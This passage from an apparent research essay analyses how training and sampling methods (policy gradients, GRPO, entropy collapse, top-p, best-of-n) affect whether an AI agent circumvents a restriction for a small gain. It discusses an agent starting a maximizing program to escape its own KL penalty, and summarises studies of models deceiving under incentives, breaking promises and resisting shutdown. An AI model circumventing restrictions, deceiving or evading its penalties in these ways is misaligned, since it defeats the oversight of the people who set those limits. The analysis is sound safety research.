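Rare actions rise much more slowly, since each step is proportional to the action's own probability. If the policy starts by circumventing once in a million jobs, it takes about 125 million steps to reach even odds with a gap of 0.01. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give an example with three actions that earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the policy starts with probabilities of 5, 1 and 94 percent, it is close to optimal after 100 steps. When it starts with 1, 5 and 94 percent, the second-best action grows faster at first and becomes dominant. The best action then has a tiny probability and earns only about 0.1 more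 than the average, so the policy takes more than 7,000 steps to shift away from the second-best action. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), a survey, reports that in some tasks with many situations the delay grows exponentially or faster.

This slowness depends on the method. Agarwal and colleagues also analysed the natural policy gradient, which corrects each step for how strongly the parameters affect the probabilities. For a single decision, it multiplies the odds of circumventing by exp(ηg) at every step. After t steps the log-odds are

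ln[π_ref(circumvent) / π_ref(permitted)] + ηtg,

with the starting policy as the reference. This is exactly the KL-regularized policy at a temperature of 1/(ηt). With a step size of 0.4 and a gap of 0.01, a policy that started at one in a million circumvents 1.1 times in a million after 25 steps, 2.2 percent of the time after 2,500 and 99.8 percent of the time after 5,000. Nobody has chosen a temperature, but it falls with every step.

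Mei and colleagues proved that with an entropy bonus of weight τ, training converges to the softmax policy instead, and does so much faster. They regard the remaining softness as a bias and discuss removing it by switching the bonus off after a while or shrinking it gradually. Either method moves the policy toward exact maximization again.

### When many answers tie for best

Dymetman points out that many policies maximize expected reward when a checker gives every correct answer the same reward. Always giving one correct answer earns as much as spreading probability over all of them. Adding a vanishingly small KL penalty singles out what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference policy with its wrong answers removed and the correct ones kept in their original proportions.

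Training without a penalty can produce a different policy. Suppose the permitted plan starts at 10 percent, the circumventing plan at 1 percent and failure at 89 percent, and the checker rewards both plans equally. The basic policy gradient initially pushes up the permitted plan ten times as strongly because it is ten times as common. By the time failures are down to 1 percent, the permitted plan is about 250 times as likely as the circumventing one, which has fallen to 0.4 percent, compared with 9 percent in the filtered model. Equal rewards help the designers here only because the permitted plan started out more likely. If the two plans' starting probabilities were swapped, the policy would end up circumventing almost every time, for no gain in reward. The natural policy gradient would keep the ratio at ten to one, since it multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded plans by the same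 factor.

Dymetman cites evidence that after this kind of training, real models' first answers are right more often, but the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds can fall, sometimes below that of the untrained model. In Dymetman's three-token example, the trained policy's entropy drops from about 3.1 to 0.04 as the penalty weight shrinks, while the filtered model's entropy is about 2.0.

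Self-distillation sharpens a policy even among equally correct answers. A copy of the model is given a correct answer and then scores the model's own attempts, token by token. Nicolicioiu and colleagues show that the copy tends to give higher scores to attempts that resemble the answer it was given, which is usually a common one. In their simulation with two equally rewarded regions, the self-distilled policy converged on one region at every penalty weight. They also trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to find paths through graphs that had both short and long routes. The self-distilled models did well on graphs like those in training but failed completely on a test that required a variety of routes.

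### Falling entropy in reasoning models

Developers usually track sharpening by measuring the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes training Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics. With standard methods, entropy fell quickly, and nearly all the answers in some sampled groups were the same. The researchers call this entropy collapse. Their first run with GRPO scored 30 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 47 percent for an earlier system built on the same model.

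The same thing happens to agents. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. If the unit is nats, that is like going from a 95–5 split between two tokens to a 99–1 split. *Long-MDR* (2026) trained research agents that use tools for 75 or more turns, and found that entropy could drop sharply while reward was still well below what the agents could eventually reach. In long tasks, one early choice can decide which sources the agent ever looks at.

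*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) found that, at the token level, updates that lower entropy consistently outweigh those that raise it. *UloRL* (2025) attributes much of the fall in entropy to tokens that the model has already mastered. When the researchers left out tokens in correct answers that already had a probability above 0.99, entropy rose during training instead of falling in all three models they tested.

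GRPO also removes much of the protection that a slow gradient gives against small reward gaps. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 15 of 16 sampled plans comply and earn 1.00, while one circumvents and earns 1.01. The circumventing plan's adjusted reward is √15, or about 3.9. It would be the same if the plan had earned 1.0001 or 2, because the division cancels the size of the gap when all the other rewards tie. If rewards within the group also vary for other reasons, a gain of 0.01 has little effect.

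Entropy can fall without a model becoming more sensitive to small gains. A model that learns that one method works and another fails should become more certain, which lowers its entropy even at a constant temperature. Long-MDR distinguishes this kind of convergence from collapse. Average token entropy can also miss changes that matter for a restriction, since a plan's probability can rise from one in a million to 2 percent with hardly any effect on the average. Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that token entropy didn't track whether their models' answers used different strategies. More worryingly, *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models with more severe collapse were also worse calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy less well. Such a model may commit firmly to a plan whose apparent advantage is an error.

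### Why developers drop the KL penalty

The DAPO recipe omits the KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) also omits it, because other researchers had found its effect on reasoning tasks negligible or harmful, but cites a paper arguing that the penalty preserves entropy and makes models less likely to overfit to misleading rewards. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), a report on a model for business use, adopts and extends DAPO's approach.

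These are reasonable grounds for omitting the penalty when the task is mathematics and a program checks the answer, since an unusual proof does no harm. They don't apply to an agent whose reference policy is what keeps a forbidden action rare. Without the penalty, a one-in-a-million action can come to dominate even if its gain is below 13.8τ. The only remaining limits are the number of training steps and whether the action is ever sampled.

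### Methods that keep entropy up

Most remedies for entropy collapse are meant to raise test scores. The best known is DAPO's Clip-Higher. PPO, which GRPO builds on, reuses each batch of samples for several updates, and stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once it is 20 percent above its value when the batch was drawn. A token at 1 percent can therefore rise only to about 1.2 percent per batch, while a token at 90 percent is effectively unrestricted because its limit is 108 percent. Clip-Higher raises the limit on increases to 28 percent, which gives rare tokens more room. Entropy went up, and the AIME score rose from 36 to 38 percent. With all of DAPO's changes, it reached 50 percent.

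Clip-Higher preserves alternatives by making it easier for rare actions to become more likely, including actions that the designers would prefer to stay rare. If a single token with a probability of one in a million led to circumvention of a restriction, and the limit held exactly, that token would need at least 72 batches to reach 50 percent under the old limit and at least 54 under the new one.

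An entropy bonus has a similar drawback. The policy that maximizes reward plus entropy doesn't depend on where training began, so if training converged, a circumventing plan with a gain of 0.01 would end up at least as likely as the permitted plan, however rare the circumventing plan had been. Even so, the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that a bonus weight of 0.005 prevented collapse more effectively than 0.001 and gave better test results.

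Other fixes have limited effect. *STARE* (2026) notes that sampling at a higher temperature during training only delays the collapse, and that clipping rarely takes effect when developers make just one update per batch. Long-MDR intervenes only after a collapse, when it restores an earlier checkpoint and resumes training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that some small details of the code caused collapse in methods that should in theory have avoided it.

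### The temperature setting at decoding

When a language model generates text, its temperature setting divides the logarithms of the next-token probabilities before sampling, so a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. This temperature applies to the probabilities of tokens, whereas τ applies to the utilities of plans.

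The two are easiest to compare when a single token decides the plan. A token temperature T then divides the policy's log-odds by T:

(reference log-odds + g/τ) / T.

If the reference policy is uniform, sampling at token temperature T gives a softmax policy with a temperature of τT, so lowering T sharpens the response to utility. If the reference policy is not uniform, lowering T also sharpens the reference policy's preferences. For example, a KL-regularized policy with a reference probability of one in a million for circumventing, a utility gap of 0.01 and a τ of 0.001 circumvents 2.2 percent of the time. This falls to 0.05 percent at a T of 0.5 and to zero under greedy decoding, even though circumventing has the higher utility. With τ at 0.0005, greedy decoding raises the rate from 99.8 to 100 percent. Greedy decoding switches plans at the point where the two are equally probable, which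 here is a utility gap of 13.8τ rather than zero.

When a plan takes several tokens, greedy decoding may not even find the most probable plan. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to four plans:

| Plan | Probability |
|---|---|
| Run the job now | 21% |
| Run the job tonight | 20% |
| Run the job tomorrow | 19% |
| Borrow another team's processors | 40% |

"Run" has a probability of 60 percent as the first word, so greedy decoding writes "Run" and then the likeliest continuation. The resulting plan is to run the job now, although borrowing is almost twice as probable. If the machines will be closed tonight and tomorrow, two of the plans are ruled out. Suppose the other two keep their relative probabilities. "Run" then drops to 34 percent, and greedy decoding chooses to borrow. No fixed ranking of the plans can produce both choices, because an agent that ranked running the job now above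 borrowing would still do so after losing two options it hadn't chosen. A model can therefore be fully deterministic without maximizing anything over plans.

Some sampling settings exclude rare tokens entirely. DAPO tested its model with a token temperature of 1.0 and "top-p" sampling at 0.7, which keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach a total probability of at least 70 percent. Suppose circumvention takes six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance, and a single ordinary token has the other nine-tenths. This setting keeps only the ordinary token, so circumvention becomes impossible. Unlike a KL penalty, top-p sampling can reduce a probability to exactly zero. The protection disappears once training makes the first unusual token common enough, or when someone runs the model with a different setting. Tests with top-p sampling also don't measure how often the model would circumvent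 without it.

### Picking the best of many samples

Developers can also improve a model's answers without further training. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers, a scoring program rates them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The final choice is an exact maximization over the samples, however soft the model's own policy is.

Suppose each answer has a probability of 0.001 of circumventing a restriction, and such answers score slightly higher than all the permitted ones. Among 1,000 samples, the chance of at least one circumventing answer is

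1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63.

Selection picks a circumventing answer whenever one appears. The table compares this with a KL-regularized policy whose reference policy also circumvents one time in a thousand, assuming all permitted answers score the same.

| Lead of the circumventing answer | Best of 1,000 | KL penalty, τ = 0.1 | KL penalty, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.0001 | practically 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
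| 0.0001 | 63% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 63% | 0.11% | 0.27% |
| 0.1 | 63% | 0.27% | 96% |
| 1 | 63% | 96% | practically 100% |

Under best-of-n, as under exact maximization, the choice probabilities jump when one option's utility lead crosses zero. A KL-regularized policy would need a penalty weight of about 0.0013 to circumvent 63 percent of the time for a gain of 0.01, and a weight a hundred times smaller to do so for a gain of 0.0001.

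A low KL divergence doesn't rule out this behaviour. Rank all possible answers by score, and let u be the share of the model's probability that lies below a given answer. For a single sample, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, its density is n uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, and since the average of ln u is −1/n, it comes to

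ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,000 this is about 5.9 nats. It is an upper bound because ties between answers reduce the divergence. All the permitted answers tie in the example, so the divergence is only 3.7 nats.

The result depends on the circumventing answer scoring higher than the best permitted one. If scores vary for other reasons, a small average lead matters little. Suppose one of 1,000 sampled answers is circumventing, each answer's score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, and circumventing answers score 0.01 higher on average. The highest-scoring sample is then the circumventing answer only about 0.14 percent of the time, because the best permitted answers score far above a typical circumventing one. Developers could also soften the selection by drawing from the samples with probabilities proportional to exp(score/τ). With one circumventing answer among 1,000,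 a lead of 0.01 and a τ of 0.1, the chance of selecting that answer would be about 0.11 percent.

Best-of-n also has a limit that a KL penalty lacks, because it can multiply an answer's probability by at most n. With 1,000 samples, a circumvention with a probability of one in a million reaches only 0.1 percent, however high its score. This limit applies to a single round, but developers sometimes train a model on its own winning answers and repeat the process. If the model copies the winners perfectly and the circumvention always scores highest, its probability rises to 0.1 percent after the first round, 63 percent after the second and practically 100 percent after the third.

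## Whether more capable agents come closer to exact maximization

Developers can sharpen a policy by training without a penalty, sampling at a low temperature or using best-of-n selection. Growing capability might also sharpen it, even if developers don't intend it. The arguments for this are based on the number of plans a capable agent must search, the decreasing effort that thinking requires, the risk of exploitation and the agent's ability to build its own successor.

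### Searching a very large number of plans

A softmax policy over N options can lose up to τ ln N in expected utility. This usually matters little with two plans, but it can matter a lot in a long task, which allows many more. Suppose a plan has 20 steps with ten possible actions at each, which makes 10²⁰ plans. One plan finishes the job and is worth 1, and the rest are worth 0. At a temperature of 0.1, a softmax agent picks the successful plan about twice in ten quadrillion attempts, because that plan has a weight of exp(10), or about 22,000, while the failures have a combined weight of about 10²⁰. The table gives the temperature at which the agent would succeed 99 percent of the time, and the effect of a 0.01 utility gain at that temperature.

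| Steps in a plan | Temperature needed | Factor by which a gain of 0.01 multiplies the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.020 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.0043 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.00043 | 10 billion |

An agent that applied softmax to thousand-step plans would therefore have to be close to an exact maximizer to be of any use.

This calculation assumes that the agent starts with every plan equally likely, which no trained system does. Suppose the reference policy gives the best plans a total probability of p. Restricting the reference policy to those plans achieves the highest available utility, with a KL divergence of ln(1/p). The KL-regularized optimum scores at least as well on utility minus τ times the KL divergence, so its expected utility is at most τ ln(1/p) below the highest available. If the reference policy is uniform and only one of N plans is best, this limit is again τ ln N.

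With a good reference policy, the limit is much lower. If the reference policy already finishes the job one time in ten, a KL-regularized agent at a temperature of 0.1 finishes it 99.96 percent of the time, however many plans there are, while a gain of 0.01 multiplies the odds of circumventing by only 1.105. Because the agent's skill comes from the reference policy, the temperature can stay well above the gain.

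This reply is weaker for tasks that the reference policy rarely completes. Suppose the reference policy finds a permitted solution once in a billion attempts and a circumventing one once in a million, and both earn the same reward. At any temperature low enough for the agent to succeed regularly, 99.9 percent of its successes will be circumventions, even though they earn no more than permitted solutions.

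Developers may also move skill into the reference policy by training in rounds, using each round's result as the reference for the next. Each fully trained round adds g/τ to the log-odds, so 100 rounds at a penalty weight of 0.1 protect a restriction no better than one round at 0.001.

### Considering only a few plans

Some alignment researchers reject the idea that a capable agent scores every possible plan. Somebody going to the shops considers perhaps three ways of doing it, and most of their skill lies in the knowledge and habits that bring those three to mind. A search through all possible plans would also find the ones that benefit most from mistakes in the agent's judgement. An agent that understood this would avoid such a search because it wants plans that are actually good. On this view, agents move away from exact maximization over all plans as they become more capable.

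Critics reply that the agent still maximizes over the plans it considers. People consider few plans, yet they fall for scams and destructive ideologies, including some they thought up themselves. An AI that did as much thinking as a whole society might come across many more such ideas. Critics also expect an agent that maximizes to beat one that doesn't if both have equal resources.

Suppose each plan that occurs to an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of being a circumvention. An agent that exactly maximizes over three plans will circumvent at most about three times in a million, however large the gain. One that exactly maximizes over a million plans will do so up to 63 percent of the time. Circumvention therefore stays rare if greater capability mainly improves the agent's first few ideas, but it can become common if greater capability mainly lets the agent consider more plans.

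### When thinking gets cheaper

In the economic theory of rational inattention, choices vary because learning what the options are worth takes effort. A person decides how much to learn before choosing and loses τ units of utility for each nat of information. In 2015 Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed that the best choice probabilities then have the same form as a KL-regularized policy. Their formula replaces the reference policy with P₀, the average probability of choosing each option across all the situations the person might face.

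Suppose circumventing is worth 0.01 more than complying in half of all jobs and 0.01 less in the other half, and the agent can't tell which without thinking. If thinking reduces utility by 0.1 per nat of information, the agent should think very little. The best policy acquires 0.00125 nats per job, which reduces utility by 0.000125. It picks the better plan 52.5 percent of the time, which gains 0.00025 over tossing a coin, before subtracting the utility lost to thinking. If thinking reduces utility by only 0.001 per nat, the best policy picks the better plan 99.995 percent of the time.

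Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun developed a related theory of bounded rationality. Their agent starts with a fixed prior policy and incurs a penalty for every nat by which deliberation moves it away from that policy. The size of the penalty reflects the agent's limited computing resources. If the penalty is smaller for more capable agents, their τ is lower, and the same small gain makes circumventing more likely. The theory would predict the pattern among chess players, whose serious mistakes become rarer with skill.

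Rational inattention offers even less protection when the agent already knows about the gain, because it holds the agent back only while the agent is unsure which plan is better. If the agent knows that circumventing is worth 0.01 more in every job, it has nothing to learn, so P₀ for circumventing is 1 and the agent circumvents every time, however hard information is to get.

Faster thinking doesn't change a penalty weight set by a developer. The best policy under a KL penalty of weight 0.1 is the same for a quick learner as for a slow one, though the quick learner may get closer to it. The same is true of an entropy bonus. The argument that faster thinking brings agents closer to exact maximization therefore applies to agents whose choices vary because of ignorance or error. If an agent's choices vary because of both error and its training objective, greater ability removes the errors but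 leaves the randomness that the developers trained in.

### Avoiding exploitation

Another argument starts from theorems in decision theory. An agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility if its preferences satisfy four conditions:

- completeness (it can compare any two options);
- transitivity (its preferences don't run in a circle);
- continuity (it will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome for the sake of a better one);
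- independence (adding the same chance of some third outcome to both options doesn't reverse its preference).

An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a penny for each swap and end up with what it started with, three pennies poorer. According to this argument, developers and competitors will tend to weed out systems that lose money like this, so capable agents will satisfy the conditions.

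A softmax agent can also be exploited in a simpler way. Suppose somebody repeatedly offers it the chance to pay 0.01 for nothing. At a temperature of 0.1, it accepts 47.5 percent of the time and loses about 4.75 over 1,000 offers. An exact maximizer never accepts, and a KL-regularized agent hardly ever does if its reference policy accepts such an offer only once in a million times. Its expected loss over 1,000 offers is about 0.00001. A good reference policy can therefore protect an agent from this exploitation without a low temperature.

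Philosophers have found problems at each stage of the argument. Nobody has found a series of trades that guarantees a loss for an agent that violates continuity. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid even the tiniest risk of some terrible outcome, which is odd but doesn't guarantee a loss.

Avoiding exploitation is also less useful than it seems. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when every director is consistent, yet companies survive in highly competitive markets. People who take advantage of others mostly rely on force, fraud or better information, and consistent preferences don't protect against those. Consistency also takes effort that might instead make the agent better at something else, such as finance, and calculating expected utilities over a detailed description of the world is computationally intractable. These points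 are compatible with a weaker conclusion, that competitive pressure moves agents towards consistency in situations they often meet or where others could exploit them.

The conclusion also predicts very little by itself, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function. A shopper who pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple might like different foods at different times. Utility functions can cover an agent's actions as well as their results. A trading agent, for example, might assign no value to profit from illegal trades. Chess programs consider only legal moves, and they play far better than any human without trying to hack the tournament software.

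So even if capable agents become exact maximizers, g can still be negative, provided training gave them a stable preference for respecting the restriction. The theorems don't address whether training will produce that preference.

### Building a sharper successor

A softmax agent might replace itself with an agent closer to exact maximization. Suppose each job offers two options with utilities of 1 and 1.01. At a temperature of 0.1, a softmax agent gets an expected utility of 1.00525 per job, while an exact maximizer would get 1.01. If the agent judges successors by expected utility alone, handing over the work to an exact maximizer gains 0.00475 per job. It would hand over a single job 51 percent of the time. If one choice hands over 1,000 jobs, the gain is 4.75 and the agent would make that choice practically every time. The gain is larger because a single choice has a lasting effect, as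 it does when an agent edits a quota setting.

The result changes if the agent's objective includes the entropy term. The exact maximizer then scores 0.064 lower per job, so the agent has no reason to prefer a sharper successor. The same is true of a KL penalty, as long as the penalty applies to the successor's actions.

If the penalty covers only the agent's own actions, the agent can get around it by delegating. Suppose a KL-regularized agent at a temperature of 0.1 could start a program that takes over its jobs and always picks the highest-valued plan. The reference policy starts such a program with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The agent incurs a single penalty of about 0.92 and gains almost 0.01 on each job, so it is more likely than not to start the program if there are more than about 92 jobs. If starting programs is a routine part of the work, with a reference probability of 1 in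 10, 22 jobs are enough.

On Arbital, Yudkowsky raises this problem for mild optimization in general. In his pink-car example, the agent may accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95, and turning itself into a maximizer is probably one such plan. The agent approves of its own way of thinking but also of others, so it is "reflectively consistent" without being "reflectively stable". He adds that the change needn't be as dramatic as building a new AI, because at many points in a plan, taking the top-ranked solution is as easy as taking a random good one.

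Yudkowsky sees some progress in Jessica Taylor's idea of a quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the best 1 percent of what a baseline policy might do. This quantilizer can make an action at most 100 times more likely than it was under the baseline, so a circumvention that had a one-in-a-million chance can rise to at most one in 10,000, however much utility it gains. He notes that a quantilizer is less likely than the 0.95 agent to rewrite itself or build a stronger optimizer, because that would narrow the outcomes too much.

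The limit depends on applying the rule to whole plans. If a circumvention takes six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance under the baseline, and each step ranks highest when the agent reaches it, a quantilizer that chooses step by step takes all six with certainty. Yudkowsky also worries that a quantilizer may deliberately fall short of good long-term results if they are very unlikely under the baseline.

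As a remedy, he suggested counting the optimization done by anything the agent builds as part of its own, so that only an equally mild successor would qualify as a mild solution. He thought this would be hard to study in the machine-learning systems of the time or even in toy problems.

A model trained with a KL penalty need not value the penalty itself. It may have learned to value the reward, or something else that correlated with it, and to judge successors by that. An agent with circular preferences may also have reason to be cautious about creating a consistent successor, because the successor must lack at least one of those preferences and may spend resources on swaps that the original agent thinks make things worse.

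### Consistency in language models

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested 23 language models for consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. They then fitted a statistical model in which each event's utility is an average value plus normally distributed noise.

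Models with higher scores on a general knowledge test had more consistent preferences. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of options, compared with the 25 percent that random choices would produce. Larger models were also more decisive, and the utility they gave a lottery was closer to the average utility of its outcomes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

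These results support the claim that consistency grows with scale, but they are weaker evidence about temperature. A softmax agent picks the better of two options more than half the time at any temperature, so its majority choices never form a cycle. A lower temperature would make choices more decisive, but greater decisiveness could equally come from larger utility gaps, because choice probabilities depend only on the ratio of the gap to the temperature. A model that names its top option 60 percent of the time is also still well short of exact maximization.

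Stated preferences may also be a poor guide to behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) gave language models 24 personas and compared their answers to 15 standard preference tests with their play in three games about shared resources. Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict play. Preferences estimated from one game helped predict play in the others, so the models' behaviour wasn't arbitrary. The paper's choice model, which allows for limited planning, imprecision, habit and random lapses, predicted new choices better than a benchmark that assumed optimal planning.

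*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) questions whether models become more coherent as they become more capable. It divides a model's errors into a systematic part (bias) and an inconsistent part (variance), and finds that how the inconsistent share changes with capability depends on the difficulty of the task. In a synthetic environment, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew. However, inconsistent errors can become rarer even as their share of all errors rises. If the error rate falls from 20 to 4 percent while the inconsistent share rises from half to three-quarters, the rate of inconsistent errors falls from 10 to 3 percent. More capable models might then respond more sharply to differences in value on most tasks, even though their remaining mistakes look more random.

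### Estimates of precision

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) fitted the logit rule to language models playing a bluffing game. Each player gets a secret number from 1 to 6 and claims to have a number at least that high, and the opponent may challenge the claim. The last column converts each estimate into the chance of picking the better of two options that differ by one point.

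| Model | Precision λ | 95% interval | Picks an option worth one point more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.11 | 0.93–1.31 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 0.73–1.00 | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 0.70–0.86 | 68% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.62 | 0.56–0.68 | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.47–0.58 | 63% |

GPT-4o-mini had the highest estimated precision, which would be unlikely if precision grew with capability. But these estimates are poor measures of how sharply the models respond to value. The payoffs in the fitted formula differ from those in the game the models played, and a fixed tendency to bluff predicted new choices at least as well as the logit rule did. GPT-4o-mini's bluffing also depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, rising from 8 percent of low numbers with the original text to about two-thirds with plainer versions, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59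 percent. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, estimated precision was practically zero for every model with usable data.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun had to withdraw their earlier figures for two other models because the figures reflected the software's behavior rather than the models' choices. Those models had often used up their word limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, and the software had silently replaced the blank responses with a fixed move.

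Precision (λ) also depends on the units of payoff. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) cites estimates for people of 4 to 16 when utilities run from 0 to 1. For decisions worth about half a cent, those estimates become 800 to 3,200 per dollar. Halving the sampling temperature doubles the fitted precision of a one-token choice. Ranking models by λ therefore isn't very informative unless the payoffs and sampling settings are the same.

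### Random on average, predictable in each prompt

*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) used a game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by not matching. The matcher's prize for one action was two, four or eight times the base prize. In the Nash equilibrium, the matcher chooses that action half the time, whatever its prize. When the prize was eight times the base, six models that reasoned before answering chose the action 95 to 99.7 percent of the time, similar to the 96 percent of people who chose it in an earlier experiment.

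When the prize was only twice the base, the models chose each action about half the time because nearly every reply picked the action listed first, and Foster had listed each action first in half the prompts. Softmax would also give an even split at a tie. Gemma 4 picked the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies. At the two higher multiples, it gave the same answer in all 40 repetitions for 65 of 72 prompts. A model can therefore behave almost deterministically in each situation and still resemble softmax on average. This also makes it unclear what a near-even split means in the tests by Mazeika and colleagues, who averaged over both orders of each pair.

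Designers can't easily add the missing randomness by instructing a model to act randomly. When Foster told the models to choose an action with a stated probability between 1 and 99 percent, none did so reliably without a tool that supplied random numbers.

Foster also varied the base prize from $10 to $1,000, and no tenfold increase changed a model's average share by more than 4.4 percentage points. A temperature fixed in dollars would normally predict larger changes. The models might judge gaps relative to the stakes, as people seem to. But many choices were already so one-sided that bigger prizes couldn't have changed them much, and nobody paid the models anything.

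### Changing the size of the incentive

To see how rule-breaking depends on the size of the gain, researchers need to vary the gain while keeping everything else the same. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Think Before You Lie*. They wrote dilemmas in which honesty requires giving something up. In one, a manager praises an employee for a colleague's work, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. They asked models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families to choose between the honest and the deceptive option, and recorded the probability of each answer.

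When the models answered immediately, the honest option was the more likely one about 80 percent of the time, and its probability tended to fall as honesty required giving up more. A soft response would produce this gradual decline, but so could sharp responses with a different tipping point in each dilemma. The models' answers after reasoning lend some support to the second explanation. In the transcripts that Yuan and colleagues examined most closely, Gemma 27B gave its final recommendation a probability above 0.9, whether that was honest or deceptive. Much of the randomness came earlier, in the reasoning. Generating the reasoning again often changed a deceptive answer to an honest one, but seldom the reverse.

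Reasoning made the models more honest overall, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect, so more thinking didn't make these models better at collecting the money. It may have brought out a preference for honesty that immediate answers reflected less well. If so, reducing the compute needed for thinking would favour the restriction. An important limitation is that the experiment measured what the models recommended in a story, not what they would do with a real opportunity.

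The shutdown tests by Cullen and colleagues give mixed evidence, since smaller gains made a clear difference to Qwen3-14B but not to gpt-oss-20b.

### Why one violation rate can't reveal a temperature

Most experiments on incentives and rule-breaking compare behavior with an incentive to behavior without one. *DecepEval* (2026) reports that, on tasks with tools, incentives raised deception more than any other condition in eight of nine models. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) compared neutral, reward and pressure conditions in software work and found that the direction of the change differed between models. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a model given an incentive deceived in 51 percent of cases.

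Agents with very different ways of choosing can break a rule at the same rate, such as 51 percent. The log-odds of breaking the rule are the reference log-odds plus g/τ, so a single rate gives one equation with three unknowns (the reference log-odds, g and τ). The table lists four agents that would all produce that rate, and what each would do if every gap doubled.

| Agent | Rate now | Rate with every gap doubled |
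|---|---|---|
| Softmax, τ = 0.1, gap of 0.004 | 51% | 52% |
| KL penalty, τ = 0.1, reference of 1 in 100, gap of 0.46 | 51% | 99% |
| An agent that ignores the gap and deceives 51% of the time | 51% | 51% |
| Exact maximizer whose gap is positive in 51% of cases | 51% | 51% |

If the prompts are otherwise the same, a neutral condition gives the reference log-odds. Subtracting these from the log-odds in the incentive condition gives g/τ, the ratio of gain to temperature. A large ratio can mean a low temperature or a large gain, and separating them requires at least two incentives whose difference in value to the model is known. For example, if raising the gain from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the log-odds by 1, the temperature is 0.1. A third incentive of a different size would test whether the log-odds rise linearly with the gain.

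The last two agents in the table would look the same even under a series of incentives. To tell them apart, researchers would have to repeat each prompt many times, as Foster did, and check whether the answers vary.

The model may also never have weighed the gain against the rule. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) studied models that made public promises and then played games where breaking them could benefit the model. Most of the models broke promises without recognizing it. For such a model, g leaves out any value it places on keeping its word, and reminding it of the promise might change its behaviour more than any change in the payoff.
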